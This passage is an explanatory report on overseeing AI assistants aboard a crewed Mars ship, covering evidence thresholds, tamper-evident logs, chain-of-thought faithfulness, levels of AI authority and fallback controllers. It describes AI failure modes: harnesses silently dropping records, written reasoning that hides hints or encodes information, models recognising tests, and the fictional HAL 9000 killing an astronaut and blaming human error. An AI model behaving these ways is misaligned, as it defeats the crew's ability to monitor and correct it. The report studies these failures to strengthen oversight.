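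In the Mars version of the alarm, conventional software closes off the ventilation, and the coordinator asks the crew to move to a safe area and confirm that everyone is there. It then asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or unusual noises before leaving. A separate diagnostic program ranks three possible causes: a real leak, a false indication, and some other problem with the cooling system. If nobody noticed anything, a leak becomes less likely, but the module stays closed.

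Next, a free-flying robot already inside the closed module goes to the heat exchanger with a camera, a thermal imager and an ammonia sensor. Its task has a time limit and conditions for stopping. If the sensor works and finds nothing, the system records a measured negative, separate from a missing reading or a failed measurement. The robot finds no ammonia and the data unit is found to be in an inconsistent state, so a false indication becomes the leading explanation. The crew approves a reset, and a conventional program carries it out. The crew returns to the module only after an independent test of the cabin air, because a clean reading at one spot does not show that the whole module is safe.

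In 2015, when the only ammonia monitor in the closed part of the station had no power, a robot like this could have sampled the air within minutes without putting anyone at risk.

The prototype tested much less than the full scenario. A small tabletop robot spoke with the crew, and a second robot drove itself to a mock-up of the equipment and photographed it. The spacecraft telemetry and the ammonia reading were synthetic. The successful run shows that the parts can work together and that the limits on the coordinator held. Because the team had supplied the evidence that pointed to the right cause, the run does not show that the system would find it.

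The team has not yet measured crews' accuracy, workload or trust. They plan to test missing, delayed and conflicting evidence later. Conflicting evidence was the hardest part of the real event, and neither the scenario nor the prototype includes the rise in cabin pressure that sent the crew back to shelter. A good next test would add this pressure rise and check whether the diagnostic program identifies it as an effect of the safing.

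The robot's reading may not be fully independent. Its sensor doesn't use the faulty data unit, but in the prototype its reading goes to the same system that ranks the causes and explains them to the crew. A fault in that system could change both the reading and the explanation. If the robot also displayed the reading on itself, the crew could see it through its camera or a window and compare it with what the system reports.

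### How many negative readings are enough

A crew in shelter has to decide how much evidence it needs before going back. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose again that one ammonia alarm in 20 is real. The crew's detector misses 5 per cent of leaks, and it reports ammonia in 2 per cent of cases where there is none. If it finds nothing, the chance of a leak falls from 5 per cent to about 0.27 per cent:

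*(0.05 × 0.05) ÷ (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.0027*

This assumes that the detector is working and that the gas can reach it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that some fault makes every reading negative. The detector might send its readings through a data unit that has frozen at zero, or the fans might be off, so ammonia collects around the leak and never reaches the place where the crew takes samples. The detector would then miss 33.5 per cent of leaks (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05), and a negative reading would leave a 1.8 per cent chance of a leak.

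The table follows 100,000 alarms to show what a second reading adds.

| Evidence | Real leaks still possible | False alarms | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm alone | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
| One negative, no shared fault | 250 | 93,100 | 0.27% |
| One negative, 30% chance of a shared fault | 1,675 | 93,670 | 1.8% |
| The same, plus a second negative open to the same fault | 1,509 | 92,367 | 1.6% |
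| The same, plus a second negative from an independent detector | 84 | 91,797 | 0.09% |

If the crew has decided to return only when the chance of a leak is below 0.1 per cent, one negative reading is not enough, even without a shared fault. A second negative reading lowers the chance very little if the same fault could have affected both. A second negative from an independent detector brings the chance just below the threshold. The detector counts as independent here only if it has its own power and display, and the crew uses it in a different place or stirs the air first.

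The result depends heavily on the assumed share of alarms that are real. If it were one in five, the two negatives in the last row would leave a 0.43 per cent chance of a leak, and the crew would need a third negative. A positive reading is much simpler to act on. Even with a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, a single positive from the detector in the first example would raise the chance of a leak from 5 to 71 per cent, and the crew should stay out.

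The threshold comes from comparing two harms:

*threshold = harm of waiting for another reading ÷ harm of entering during a leak*

If entering during a leak is 1,000 times as bad as waiting another hour, the crew should enter only when the chance of a leak is below about 0.1 per cent. This threshold rises if waiting becomes more harmful, for example because carbon dioxide is building up in the shelter or vital equipment is about to overheat. It also rises if the crew wear respirators, which make entering during a leak less harmful. Two people in respirators might reasonably go in to take samples at a 1.8 per cent chance of a leak, but nobody should take a respirator off until the chance is below 0.1 per cent. The crew did much the same in 2015, when Wilmore and Virts went ahead.

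### An exercise: the antenna unit in "2001: A Space Odyssey"

In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, reports that an antenna control unit will soon fail. An astronaut, Dave Bowman, retrieves the unit from outside the ship and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL proposes putting it back and waiting for it to fail. Mission control then says HAL is mistaken, based on results from an identical computer on Earth, and HAL blames human error. A crew can practise the procedure on this case by asking how much they would learn from inspecting the unit, waiting for it to fail, and consulting the second computer.

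A clean bench test is weak evidence that HAL is wrong, because HAL predicted a future failure and the unit may work perfectly until then. Suppose the crew starts out 90 per cent sure that HAL is right, and the test detects only 60 per cent of units that are about to fail but passes 98 per cent of healthy ones. After a clean result, the unit is still 79 per cent likely to fail.

Agreement from an identical computer would have been little evidence, but the disagreement is useful because it means either one machine is damaged or the two had different data. The crew should ask Earth for the twin's input and compare it with HAL's.

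Waiting to see whether the unit fails is the best way to tell the possible causes apart, provided HAL has said when it will fail. If the unit is still working well after that time, the prediction was wrong. A second emergency could happen while the antenna is out, so the crew should have a spare unit ready and choose a time when they don't need Earth's help. The test doesn't work if HAL can make the unit fail.

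In the film, Frank Poole goes outside to put the unit back, and HAL takes control of his pod and kills him. The astronauts had already agreed to disconnect HAL if it proved to be wrong, but their test relied on a pod that HAL could control. Asking the question about common causes would have exposed this danger. Before testing a suspect computer, the crew should list everything the test depends on, including vehicles, doors and test equipment, and take those things out of the computer's control.

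## Keeping records that can be trusted later

The crew can compare HAL's data with its twin's only if someone recorded what HAL received before it predicted the failure. A log records each event in order. The crew may need the log minutes after an alarm, or a year later, when a part fails and they want to know whether there were early signs.

### What each entry must contain

Someone who reads the log later should be able to answer six questions about any report:

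- What did the sensors read?
- What data and instructions did the AI assistant receive?
- What did it answer?
- Which version of the model ran, and with which settings?
- What did the crew see, and what did they decide?
- What happened next?

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for AI agents, which are programs that carry out actions as well as answer questions. Each entry has separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that ran and what changed. On a ship, the three could easily differ. The assistant might propose restarting pump A, an astronaut might send the restart command to pump B by mistake, and both pumps might stay off.

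The entry also includes the request that a person approved, exactly as it appeared on the screen. A crew member who agreed to "restart the pump" might have refused to "restart the pump and ignore its temperature limit". The recorder identifies the software by a code calculated from the program files. Unlike a version number, this code would change if radiation damaged the stored model.

Here is a sample entry from an imaginary ammonia alarm:

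| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 4,118, linked to alarm 4,102 |
| Time | Day 212, 03:14:07 on the recorder's clock, 03:14:03 on the detector's |
| Source | Hand-held ammonia detector 2 |
| Location | Module 2, 30 cm from the heat exchanger |
| Result | Measured negative: no ammonia at or above 2 parts per million |
| Quality | Passed its self-test at 03:10 and responded to test gas on day 205 |
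| Provenance | An astronaut read the detector's own screen, typed in the result and took photograph 931 |

The result field must distinguish a measured negative from a failed measurement and from missing data. If a leak detector's air pump stalls, the entry should read "measurement failed", and if nobody takes a reading, it should read "no data". If a program stores all three as zero, the crew could mistake a stalled pump for evidence that there was no leak.

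### Raw data and the AI's interpretation

The log should store what an instrument recorded separately from the AI's interpretation of it. In the ammonia prototype that Lopez-Francos and colleagues built, the robot's photograph is the primary evidence, and the model's description is a separate entry that names the model. The system also keeps the crew's original words alongside its own summary, so a reader can see whether "a faint smell, maybe" became "odour reported".

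Raw readings also let the crew correct old mistakes. Suppose they discover in month 14 that the calibration gas for their carbon dioxide sensors had the wrong label, and that every reading has been a fifth too low. If the log holds the readings and the date of each calibration, they can multiply the affected readings by 1.25 and review every decision that relied on them. They could not do this if the log held only the assistant's verdicts, such as "air quality normal".

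The log needs the assistant's complete input, including any remarks from the crew, and the random numbers it used to choose its words. With these, someone can rerun the same question on a healthy computer and see whether the answer changes.

### Why the suspect machine needs a second writer

If only the assistant's own software writes the log, the log can omit events without any sign of a gap. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such omissions in the ordinary use of harnesses, the programs that pass messages between an AI model and its tools and record what happened. One widely used harness accepts only one tool request at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness refused them and recorded neither the requests nor its refusal. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of 28 runs, and every record looked complete.

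Careful reading does not reliably distinguish altered records from genuine ones. In one study, researchers altered 115 records in one place each and asked people and AI models whether anything had been changed. The human readers, voting in groups of three, caught 37 per cent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the genuine ones. One AI model caught 85 per cent of the altered records but wrongly suspected 42 per cent of the genuine ones.

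Keeping a second record worked far better. A separate program logged all traffic between the harness and the model, and the researchers compared this log with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the separate log had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record had been invented or changed. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records.

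The outside record needs to cover the equipment as well as the conversation. In one experiment, a harness sent the model a false message that a failed software test had passed, and wrote the same false result in its record. The message log also contained the false result, but a log of the test program showed the failure in all 11 cases. On a ship, the recorder should therefore log both what the assistant was told about a pump and the electric current the pump drew.

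*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works out what such records can prove. A single command with no matching approval disproves the claim that the crew approved every command the assistant sent, provided the approval log is complete for that period. Supporting the claim is much harder, because it requires an independent record that would have caught every command, including any the assistant's own log left out. If an hour of the approval log is missing, the right verdict on a command from that hour is "undecidable", because the approval may have been in the part that was lost.

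### A recorder, a notebook and copies on Earth

The best second record on a ship comes from a separate recorder that taps the data bus, the shared cable that carries messages between sensors, computers and equipment. The recorder should have its own power, clock and memory, so that it lies outside the fault containment region of any computer it records. It should only be able to receive data, because a recorder that could also send messages might disturb the bus if it failed.

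Such a recorder stores whatever data passes along the bus, whether or not it is correct. In the 2015 ammonia alarm, it would have recorded the data unit's false reading exactly as sent. The log therefore also needs measurements that did not travel over the bus, such as the hand-held reading in the sample entry.

Write-once storage protects entries from later changes. Some kinds of memory physically cannot be rewritten. Others rely on a small program that blocks overwriting, so they are only as trustworthy as that program.

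A computer fault cannot affect a paper notebook, and astronauts can use one to record things that no sensor measures, such as a smell, a doubt or the reason for a decision. They should number the pages, write in ink and cross out mistakes with a single line so that the original stays readable. They will not have time to write much during an emergency, but even a short entry such as "03:20, display says leak, detector says none, staying out" would settle later arguments about what they knew.

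A fault on board can't damage copies of the records on Earth. The newest entries are still at risk, because a copy takes up to 22 minutes to arrive and none will arrive during a conjunction blackout. The crew should keep a second copy of those entries in another part of the ship until mission control confirms that it has them.

### How a hash chain shows a later change

A hash function is a calculation that turns any data into a fixed-length number, which works like a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and a small change gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who used it to prove when documents were written.

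A toy version with small numbers shows how it works. The log holds three readings of the pressure difference across an air filter, in pascals, and calculates each fingerprint like this:

*fingerprint = remainder when (31 × previous fingerprint + 17 × reading) is divided by 1,009*

| Entry | Reading | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0 | 22 |
| 2 | 180 | 22 | 715 |
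| 3 | 125 | 715 | 74 |

For entry 2, 31 × 22 + 17 × 180 is 3,742, which leaves a remainder of 715.

If a software fault changes the second reading from 180 to 130, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 874 instead of the stored 715, which reveals the change. If something also replaces the 715 in entry 2 with 874, entry 3 still contains the old 715, so the two entries no longer match.

A program that recalculated entry 3 as well would make the whole chain consistent again. But the last fingerprint would then be 967, and if the crew had written 74 in the notebook, they would know that someone or something had rewritten the log. The latest fingerprint must therefore be stored elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log with the same weakness, where only an outside copy of the latest fingerprint reveals a complete rewrite.

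The notebook should also record the number of entries. If the last of three entries disappears, the first two still form a valid chain, and as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, nobody could tell it from a log that only ever had two entries.

Real systems calculate the fingerprint from the whole entry, including its time and source, commonly with a function called SHA-256. Its results are 64 characters long, so an accidental match is practically impossible. The ship could send the latest fingerprint to Earth every hour, and a crew member could copy its first 16 characters into the notebook each evening. Bindschaedler and colleagues also publish fingerprints on a public blockchain, for organisations that cannot agree on whom to trust with the record, but a crew that trusts mission control does not need this.

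A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written, or an event that nobody recorded. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to a harness, then making the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed every check in all 28 runs, while the outside record exposed every omission and invention.

### When the clocks disagree

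To work out what caused an alarm, an investigator needs to know which event came first. In 2015, three circuit cards failed their self-test two seconds after the alarm. If the cards' clock had been three seconds slow, the log would have shown them failing one second before the alarm.

Clocks drift much further than that on a long voyage. An ordinary quartz clock that gains or loses 20 parts in a million is off by 1.7 seconds after a day and about six minutes after 212 days. The recorder should therefore stamp each entry with its own time on arrival and keep the sender's time as well. It should also send a time signal to every instrument once a day and log what each clock showed. In the sample entry, the detector's clock was four seconds behind, so a reading it marked 03:14:03 was taken at 03:14:07.

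The crew should store corrections to recorded times as new entries and leave the original times alone, in case a correction is wrong. All the clocks should use the same time zone to avoid confusion like the one-hour difference between NASA's accounts of the 2015 alarm.

Bindschaedler and colleagues number their entries with a counter that only goes up, so the entries have a definite order even when a clock jumps. The counter records the order in which entries reached the recorder, which may differ from the order of events. A slow instrument's reading may arrive after the entry for a later event.

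### What fits in storage and on the radio link

The table gives a data budget for one day. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes for each log entry, and the other quantities are assumptions.

| Record | Amount | Megabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | 10,000 signals, once a second, 4 bytes each | 3,456 |
| Inspection video | 2 hours at 5 megabits a second | 4,500 |
| Pictures of the crew's screens | 100, at 500 kilobytes each | 50 |
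| The assistant's inputs and outputs | 200 exchanges, at 50 kilobytes each | 10 |
| Log entries | 20,000, at 512 bytes each | 10 |
| Latest fingerprint | 24, at 32 bytes each | Under 0.001 |
| **Total** | | **About 8,000** |

Three years of records take up about 9 terabytes, or 18 with a second copy. Inefficient software can multiply that figure. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, the outside record took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. It needed only 1.08 times as much.

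The radio link is the tighter limit. If the log gets 200 kilobits a second for eight hours a day, the ship can send 720 megabytes of it, less than a tenth of the total. The data in the last four rows of the table takes up 70 megabytes. For the sensors, the ship can send the lowest, average and highest value of each signal for every minute, which takes 173 megabytes, because an average alone could hide a brief spike. The remaining 477 megabytes have room for about three hours of full sensor data from around an alarm.

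After a 21-day blackout, the ship would have a backlog of about 5,100 megabytes of summaries and small records. The crew could clear it in 11 days by using all the spare capacity, but detailed data on any new alarm would have to wait.

If the ship runs short of storage, the crew can first delete video in which nothing happens, then reduce the sensor data from quiet days to minute-by-minute summaries. They should keep full data from the hours around every alarm, all calibration records, and all of the assistant's inputs and answers. They should also keep full data from a few randomly chosen quiet days, because any fault that nobody noticed will have occurred on a day that seemed quiet. The assistant should not choose what to delete, since it could remove evidence of its own mistakes.

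Data can be deleted without breaking the hash chain. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the chain covers a fingerprint of each entry's contents, so the system can erase the contents and leave the entry in place. It also adds an entry to record the erasure.

### Keeping score of the assistant's diagnoses

An assistant that gets slowly worse may never make a single mistake alarming enough to investigate. The crew can detect the decline from the log if they compare every diagnosis with the actual fault.

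Before flight, engineers should settle the rules for scoring the computer's diagnoses, so that nobody can later count "a cooling problem" as a correct diagnosis of a jammed valve. The recorded outcome has to come from an independent check, such as opening the filter. If the crew never finds out what was wrong, they should mark the case as unresolved.

Suppose an assistant was right in 90 per cent of its tests before launch. Its first four months might look like this:

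| Month | Right | Wrong | Unresolved | Total so far | Plausible range for its true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 56 to nearly 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17 of 20 | 62 to 97% |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 24 of 30 | 61 to 92% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 30 of 40 | 59 to 87% |

The monthly scores fall steadily, but ten cases a month are too few to show much. An assistant that was still 90 per cent accurate would get seven or fewer right in about one month out of 14, or two or three times in a three-year voyage. It would also have a 7 per cent chance of a three-month total as low as the one recorded, or lower. The chance of a four-month total as low as the one recorded is about 1 in 200, so the crew should investigate at that point.

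If the assistant was wrong in all five unresolved cases, it has been right 67 per cent of the time, and if it was right in all five, 78 per cent. Both figures are well below 90. A crew that checks the record every month has many chances to see an unlucky run, so engineers should set a strict threshold in advance, such as 1 in 100.

To find the cause, the crew can replay the inputs from month 1 with the same settings. If the answers have changed, something has happened to the model or its computer. If they are identical, the problem is probably in the new data. For example, if eight of the ten wrong diagnoses concerned one cooling loop, the crew would check that loop's sensors first.

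The score will be misleading if the crew checks only the diagnoses they doubt, because those are more likely to be wrong. They should also verify a random sample of the others. They need a separate count of faults the assistant never reported, since it can be right about everything it diagnoses and still miss half the faults.

### Whether written reasoning explains an answer

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, may not reflect how the model reached its answer, even though it seems to be an ideal record of why the assistant made a diagnosis.

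*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to show how it reached its answer. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computing steps that writing gives it, even though the words do not describe what it computes. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, where a human reader would not notice it.

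Researchers test for invented justifications by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, the kind a ship could carry. They mentioned the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the hint was the user's opinion, the average was 53.9 per cent.

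On a ship, the hint might be an astronaut's remark that the filter is probably clogged. The assistant could accept that diagnosis and justify it with several paragraphs about pressure readings, without mentioning the remark. Because the log holds the full input, an investigator can rerun the question without the remark. If the diagnosis changes, the remark influenced the original answer.

The reasoning still has some value. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked other AI models to predict how a model would answer a slightly altered question, such as one about a patient of a different age. When the predictors could read the model's explanation of its first answer, they avoided 11 to 37 per cent of the mistakes they had made without it. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

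*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that a model's reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model cannot solve the problem without writing it out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found support for this in eleven models, though only with simple hints. An assistant's written working for a leak-rate calculation is therefore probably a better record than its explanation of how it recognised a familiar fault, and the crew can check the arithmetic.

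The newest models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, mostly in tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and calls for methods that go beyond reading the reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning is still readable. In its tests of leading models, the UK's AI Security Institute has tracked several properties that make models easier to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

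Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log, partly because it varies between model versions and some developers forbid recording it. On a Mars ship, the reasoning is worth keeping because it takes little space and may help an investigator find a reading worth checking. The log should label it, like a diagnosis, as something the model wrote, and never as the cause of the answer. A sensor may have influenced the answer even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

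Before launch, engineers can measure how far to trust the onboard model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend a separate test for each kind of failure. Adding hints exposes justifications that the model invents after reaching an answer. Changing or removing steps in the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on their content. Paraphrasing the reasoning can reveal information hidden in its wording, because the model will do worse if it relied on the exact words.

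## How much authority to give an AI that cannot be fully audited

Records and tests show how often an AI assistant has been right so far. Engineers and crew still have to decide whether it may only advise the crew or also act on its answers, for example by closing a valve while they sleep.

Flight computers already act without crew approval. In 2015, software on the International Space Station stopped the fans when an ammonia alarm sounded. Engineers can read and test the rule behind that action, but they can't do this for a language model.

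### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the crew gains | What can go wrong | How the crew would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | No AI mistakes, and constant practice at diagnosis | Four busy people miss a slow fault or run out of time | Conventional alarms sound late in a fault's development, and unfinished work piles up |
| Advice only | A fast search of data and manuals, while people make every decision | The crew believes a wrong diagnosis or ignores a right one | An independent check contradicts the diagnosis |
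| Action after crew approval | The AI prepares long sequences of commands, and the crew only has to review them | Someone approves a bad command without studying it | The command has a different effect from the one the AI predicted |
| Independent action within fixed limits | A response in seconds, even if everyone is asleep | The AI does something harmful that the limits allow | A separate display lists every action, and supplies run down faster than planned |

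A ship can use all four levels of authority at once for different jobs. The AI could adjust the cabin lighting by itself, restart a pump only with approval, give advice about an engine burn and stay off during docking. Engineers can assign the levels using the checking plan, which already records how quickly each failure causes harm and whether the crew can reverse the response.

Requiring the crew to approve the AI's actions protects them only if they study each request. If the AI sends forty requests a day, the crew will soon approve them out of habit. Engineers can reduce the number by letting the AI take harmless actions without asking, and each remaining request can include the expected effect and how to undo the action.

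Some choices belong to the crew even if the AI's calculations are perfect. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) imagines an automated manoeuvre that avoids debris but adds several months to the journey. Anderson suggests that the system present several routes, with the risks of each, and let the crew choose.

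Fixed limits need to cover totals as well as single actions. If the AI may release up to 10 grams of cabin air at a time, it can release 2 kilograms in 200 permitted steps. Each permission should therefore cap the size of each action, the number per day and the total, and it should expire unless the crew renews it.

### Looking and acting

An AI with read-only access to the ship's systems can do a lot of good with little risk. It can read telemetry, search the manuals and prompt an astronaut to inspect a filter. Requesting a useless measurement wastes a few minutes of the crew's time, while shutting down a healthy pump may leave them without cooling. The ammonia prototype by Lopez-Francos and colleagues limits its AI in this way, and a ship could do the same with any other assistant.

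Some measurements change the vehicle. In 2015 controllers restarted a water pump partly to check its pressures. A test might also use up an irreplaceable chemical tube, or send a robot through a hatch that should stay closed. Engineers can classify an action as a change if it moves equipment, uses something up or removes a protection, whatever its purpose.

The AI can also mislead the crew through its choice of measurements. If it requests five readings that could support a wrong diagnosis and none that could disprove it, the diagnosis will look well supported. The crew should be free to add measurements of their own.

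A written instruction to the model, such as "never send commands", is a poor way to enforce the split, because the model may not follow it. A conventional program should hold the list of permitted actions and reject everything else. If the assistant only advises, engineers can go further and give it a data connection that cannot carry commands.

### What a clean test record proves

Before they let an AI act by itself, engineers will want to know how often it does something dangerous. Suppose they can accept one dangerous action in 10,000 decisions. They run independent trials and see no failures. The chance of such a clean record is:

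*chance of no failures = (1 − failure rate)^number of trials*

If a computer's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, its chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. Completing them all therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, when no trial has failed, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is 3 divided by the number of trials.

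| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If there is a single failure, the number of trials needed for the last row rises to about 47,000. The top row uses the exact formula because the rule of thumb is inaccurate for so few trials. It shows that an assistant that correctly handled all of the five or so urgent incidents expected on a three-year voyage could still have a failure rate of almost one in two.

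A simulator can run 30,000 trials, but it is hard to make them independent. Engineers might take 100 known faults and produce 300 versions of each by changing the temperatures and timing. An assistant that misdiagnoses one version of a fault will probably misdiagnose many of the others. The engineers therefore have closer to 100 trials than 30,000 for estimating how often it will misdiagnose a new kind of fault. If it makes no errors, they can claim a rate below about 3 per cent.

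The result also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops about autonomous systems, concludes that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in its intended context. Trials with accurate sensors are weak evidence of how the computer will perform after the ship's sensors have drifted for two years.

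A language model is harder to audit because it may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2026 researchers found that some models often write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. A clean test record may therefore not predict how a model will behave in flight. This probably matters less for diagnosing a pump than for checking whether the model stays within its limits. Engineers can make trials more realistic by using recorded telemetry and the ship's ordinary displays, but the model may still recognise them as tests. Limits that a separate program enforces do not depend on whether the model recognises a test.

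### When accepting the AI is worse than having none

In an illustrative example, an unaided crew diagnoses 70 per cent of faults correctly and the AI diagnoses 90 per cent. Some time after launch, the AI's accuracy falls to 60 per cent with no outward sign, perhaps because ageing equipment no longer behaves like the equipment in its training data.

The crew may check the AI's answers. Suppose they catch and correct half of its errors and never reject a right answer. If the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, they correct 20 of the 40 errors in every 100 cases and end up with 80 right answers.

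| What the crew does | Right with the AI at 90% | Right with the AI at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Works without the AI | 70% | 70% |
| Accepts every answer | 90% | 60% |
| Checks as described | 95% | 80% |
| Checks as described, but also replaces 1 right answer in 10 with a wrong one | 86% | 74% |

Blindly accepting the AI's output becomes worse than having no AI once the AI's accuracy drops below 70 per cent. The crew may not notice the drop, since Daphne's accuracy had no significant effect on how much people trusted it. The running accuracy score is a better guide than the crew's trust, and with ten verified cases a month it would usually reveal a sudden fall to 60 per cent within two months.

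The last row shows that a clumsy check still helps when the AI is bad but makes the crew worse off when the AI is good. A crew could therefore check lightly while the score is high and more heavily once it begins to fall, as long as the cases they score include a random sample.

The same figures also support using the AI. A crew that accepted everything the AI told it would do better on average over the voyage than a crew with no AI, unless the AI spent more than two-thirds of the voyage at 60 per cent. But a good average would not protect the crew if the bad period included the arrival at Mars.

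### Crew control under NASA's rules

NASA uses a process called human-rating to certify vehicles for carrying people. According to Hodson and colleagues, designers must show, as far as possible, that the crew can recover the system after a failure and can get to safety if recovery is impossible. NASA managers must accept the evidence at formal reviews before anyone builds the avionics.

Under the human-rating requirements, the crew must be able to monitor and control the vehicle wherever necessary to carry out the mission or prevent a catastrophe. They must also be able to override automation, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. For instance, a sudden handover in the last minute before docking could be more dangerous than leaving the computer in control.

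The requirements also call for any function whose loss would be catastrophic to operate autonomously, meaning without depending on Earth. Conventional software or an astronaut can meet this requirement, so it is not a reason to give an AI control of life support.

Designers cannot use an emergency system such as launch abort to meet the requirement that a vehicle survive a set number of failures. By the same logic, a way to escape from a dangerous AI does not make the AI acceptable. Hodson and colleagues also note that the requirements offer little guidance on how to design avionics, so a team that wanted to certify a language model to control a crewed ship would have to work out much of the method with NASA.

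### What astronauts want

Anderson's dissertation at Colorado State University includes a survey of people who might fly with such an AI. It went to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its office for analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. In June and July 2025, 27 of these 123 people started the survey and 25 finished it. Eight of the 27 had flown in space.

No survey respondents preferred a fully autonomous AI. About 59 per cent chose collaboration between people and AI, and 52 per cent chose human decisions with AI as a tool, so some evidently picked both. Respondents then considered four situations: running life support, doing routine checks, repairing a carbon dioxide scrubber while a spare ran, and responding to a hole in the hull. In all four, the most popular role for the AI was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, although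 the answers varied somewhat. Nearly everyone wanted an override available at all times, which is stricter than NASA's rule.

The respondents demanded more reliability as the danger grew. In one scenario, 92 per cent wanted the AI to be error-free at least 99 per cent of the time. Engineers would need about 300 trials without an error to show that level of reliability, and the medical assistant from NASA and Google made far too many mistakes on simulated patients to do that. Respondents accepted more risk in scientific experiments, which would be a sensible place to try giving the AI more autonomy.

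The survey had so few respondents that it can only suggest what astronauts think. Anderson gives a margin of error of ±17.6 percentage points, which assumes a random sample. The respondents chose to take part, so people with strong views about AI may be over-represented. Even a random sample of this size could include no supporters of full autonomy if about one in ten of the 123 supported it.

The survey also measured only astronauts' preferences, so it cannot show whether a supervised AI would keep them safer than an independent one. Anderson recommends experiments on whether crews can recognise an AI's false statements in time to intervene.

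### A simple controller that can take over

If an AI has to act faster than a person can approve its actions, engineers can pair it with a simple controller. The AI runs the equipment until a measurement reaches a safety limit, and then the controller takes over. Unlike Orion's backup flight software, which is there for when the primary system fails, this controller can take over while the AI is still running and shows no sign of a fault.

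According to *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026), engineers can certify rule-based software, but it copes badly with situations its rules do not cover. Learned software is more capable but much harder to verify. Shojaei's design combines a learned controller with a "shield" that engineers can verify. They then have to prove only that the shield is safe, which is a much smaller job than proving that the whole AI is safe.

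The safety limit has to leave the fallback enough time to work. Suppose an AI adjusts the valves of a water cooling loop that must not freeze. The formula is:

*takeover temperature = freezing point + fastest cooling × time the fallback needs + sensor error*

As an illustration, suppose the worst valve setting cools the water by 0.5 °C a minute, the fallback needs 4 minutes to start warming it, and the sensor may read 1 °C too high. The fallback should then take over at 0 + 0.5 × 4 + 1, or 3 °C. With a limit of 1 °C, the water could freeze before the heater took effect, while a limit of 8 °C might interrupt good operation several times a day. Once the fallback has taken over, it should keep control until the crew has found out why the water reached the limit, because the AI may otherwise drive the loop straight back there.

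The fallback needs its own sensor. If it shares one with the AI and that sensor reads 5 °C too high, neither will act in time. The fallback also needs a safe state to move to, and there may be none during an engine burn.

Fallbacks suit control much better than diagnosis. Water temperature has an obvious limit that can trigger a fallback, but a wrong diagnosis does not push any reading past a limit when the AI makes it. The crew could replace a healthy filter while the real fault kept growing and every reading stayed within limits.

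The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reports that a neural network controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a very small satellite, without human intervention. The flight also carried "watchdogs", which detect when an AI is approaching a situation that nobody has verified, and "guardrails", which are meant to intervene near a safety boundary. Neither had the authority to act during the flight, so engineers learned how they would have responded but not whether they could have rescued the satellite.

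Advanced Space reports that a neural network on CAPSTONE, a small probe orbiting the Moon, designed a manoeuvre and a separate onboard safety check validated it. An earlier attempt had run into a software failure, which was an unplanned test of the error handling.

### Trials without authority

Engineers can also run the AI in shadow mode while people or conventional software control the equipment as usual. The AI receives live data and records what it would have done, but none of its commands reach the vehicle. The engineers then compare its choices with what the people or software did.

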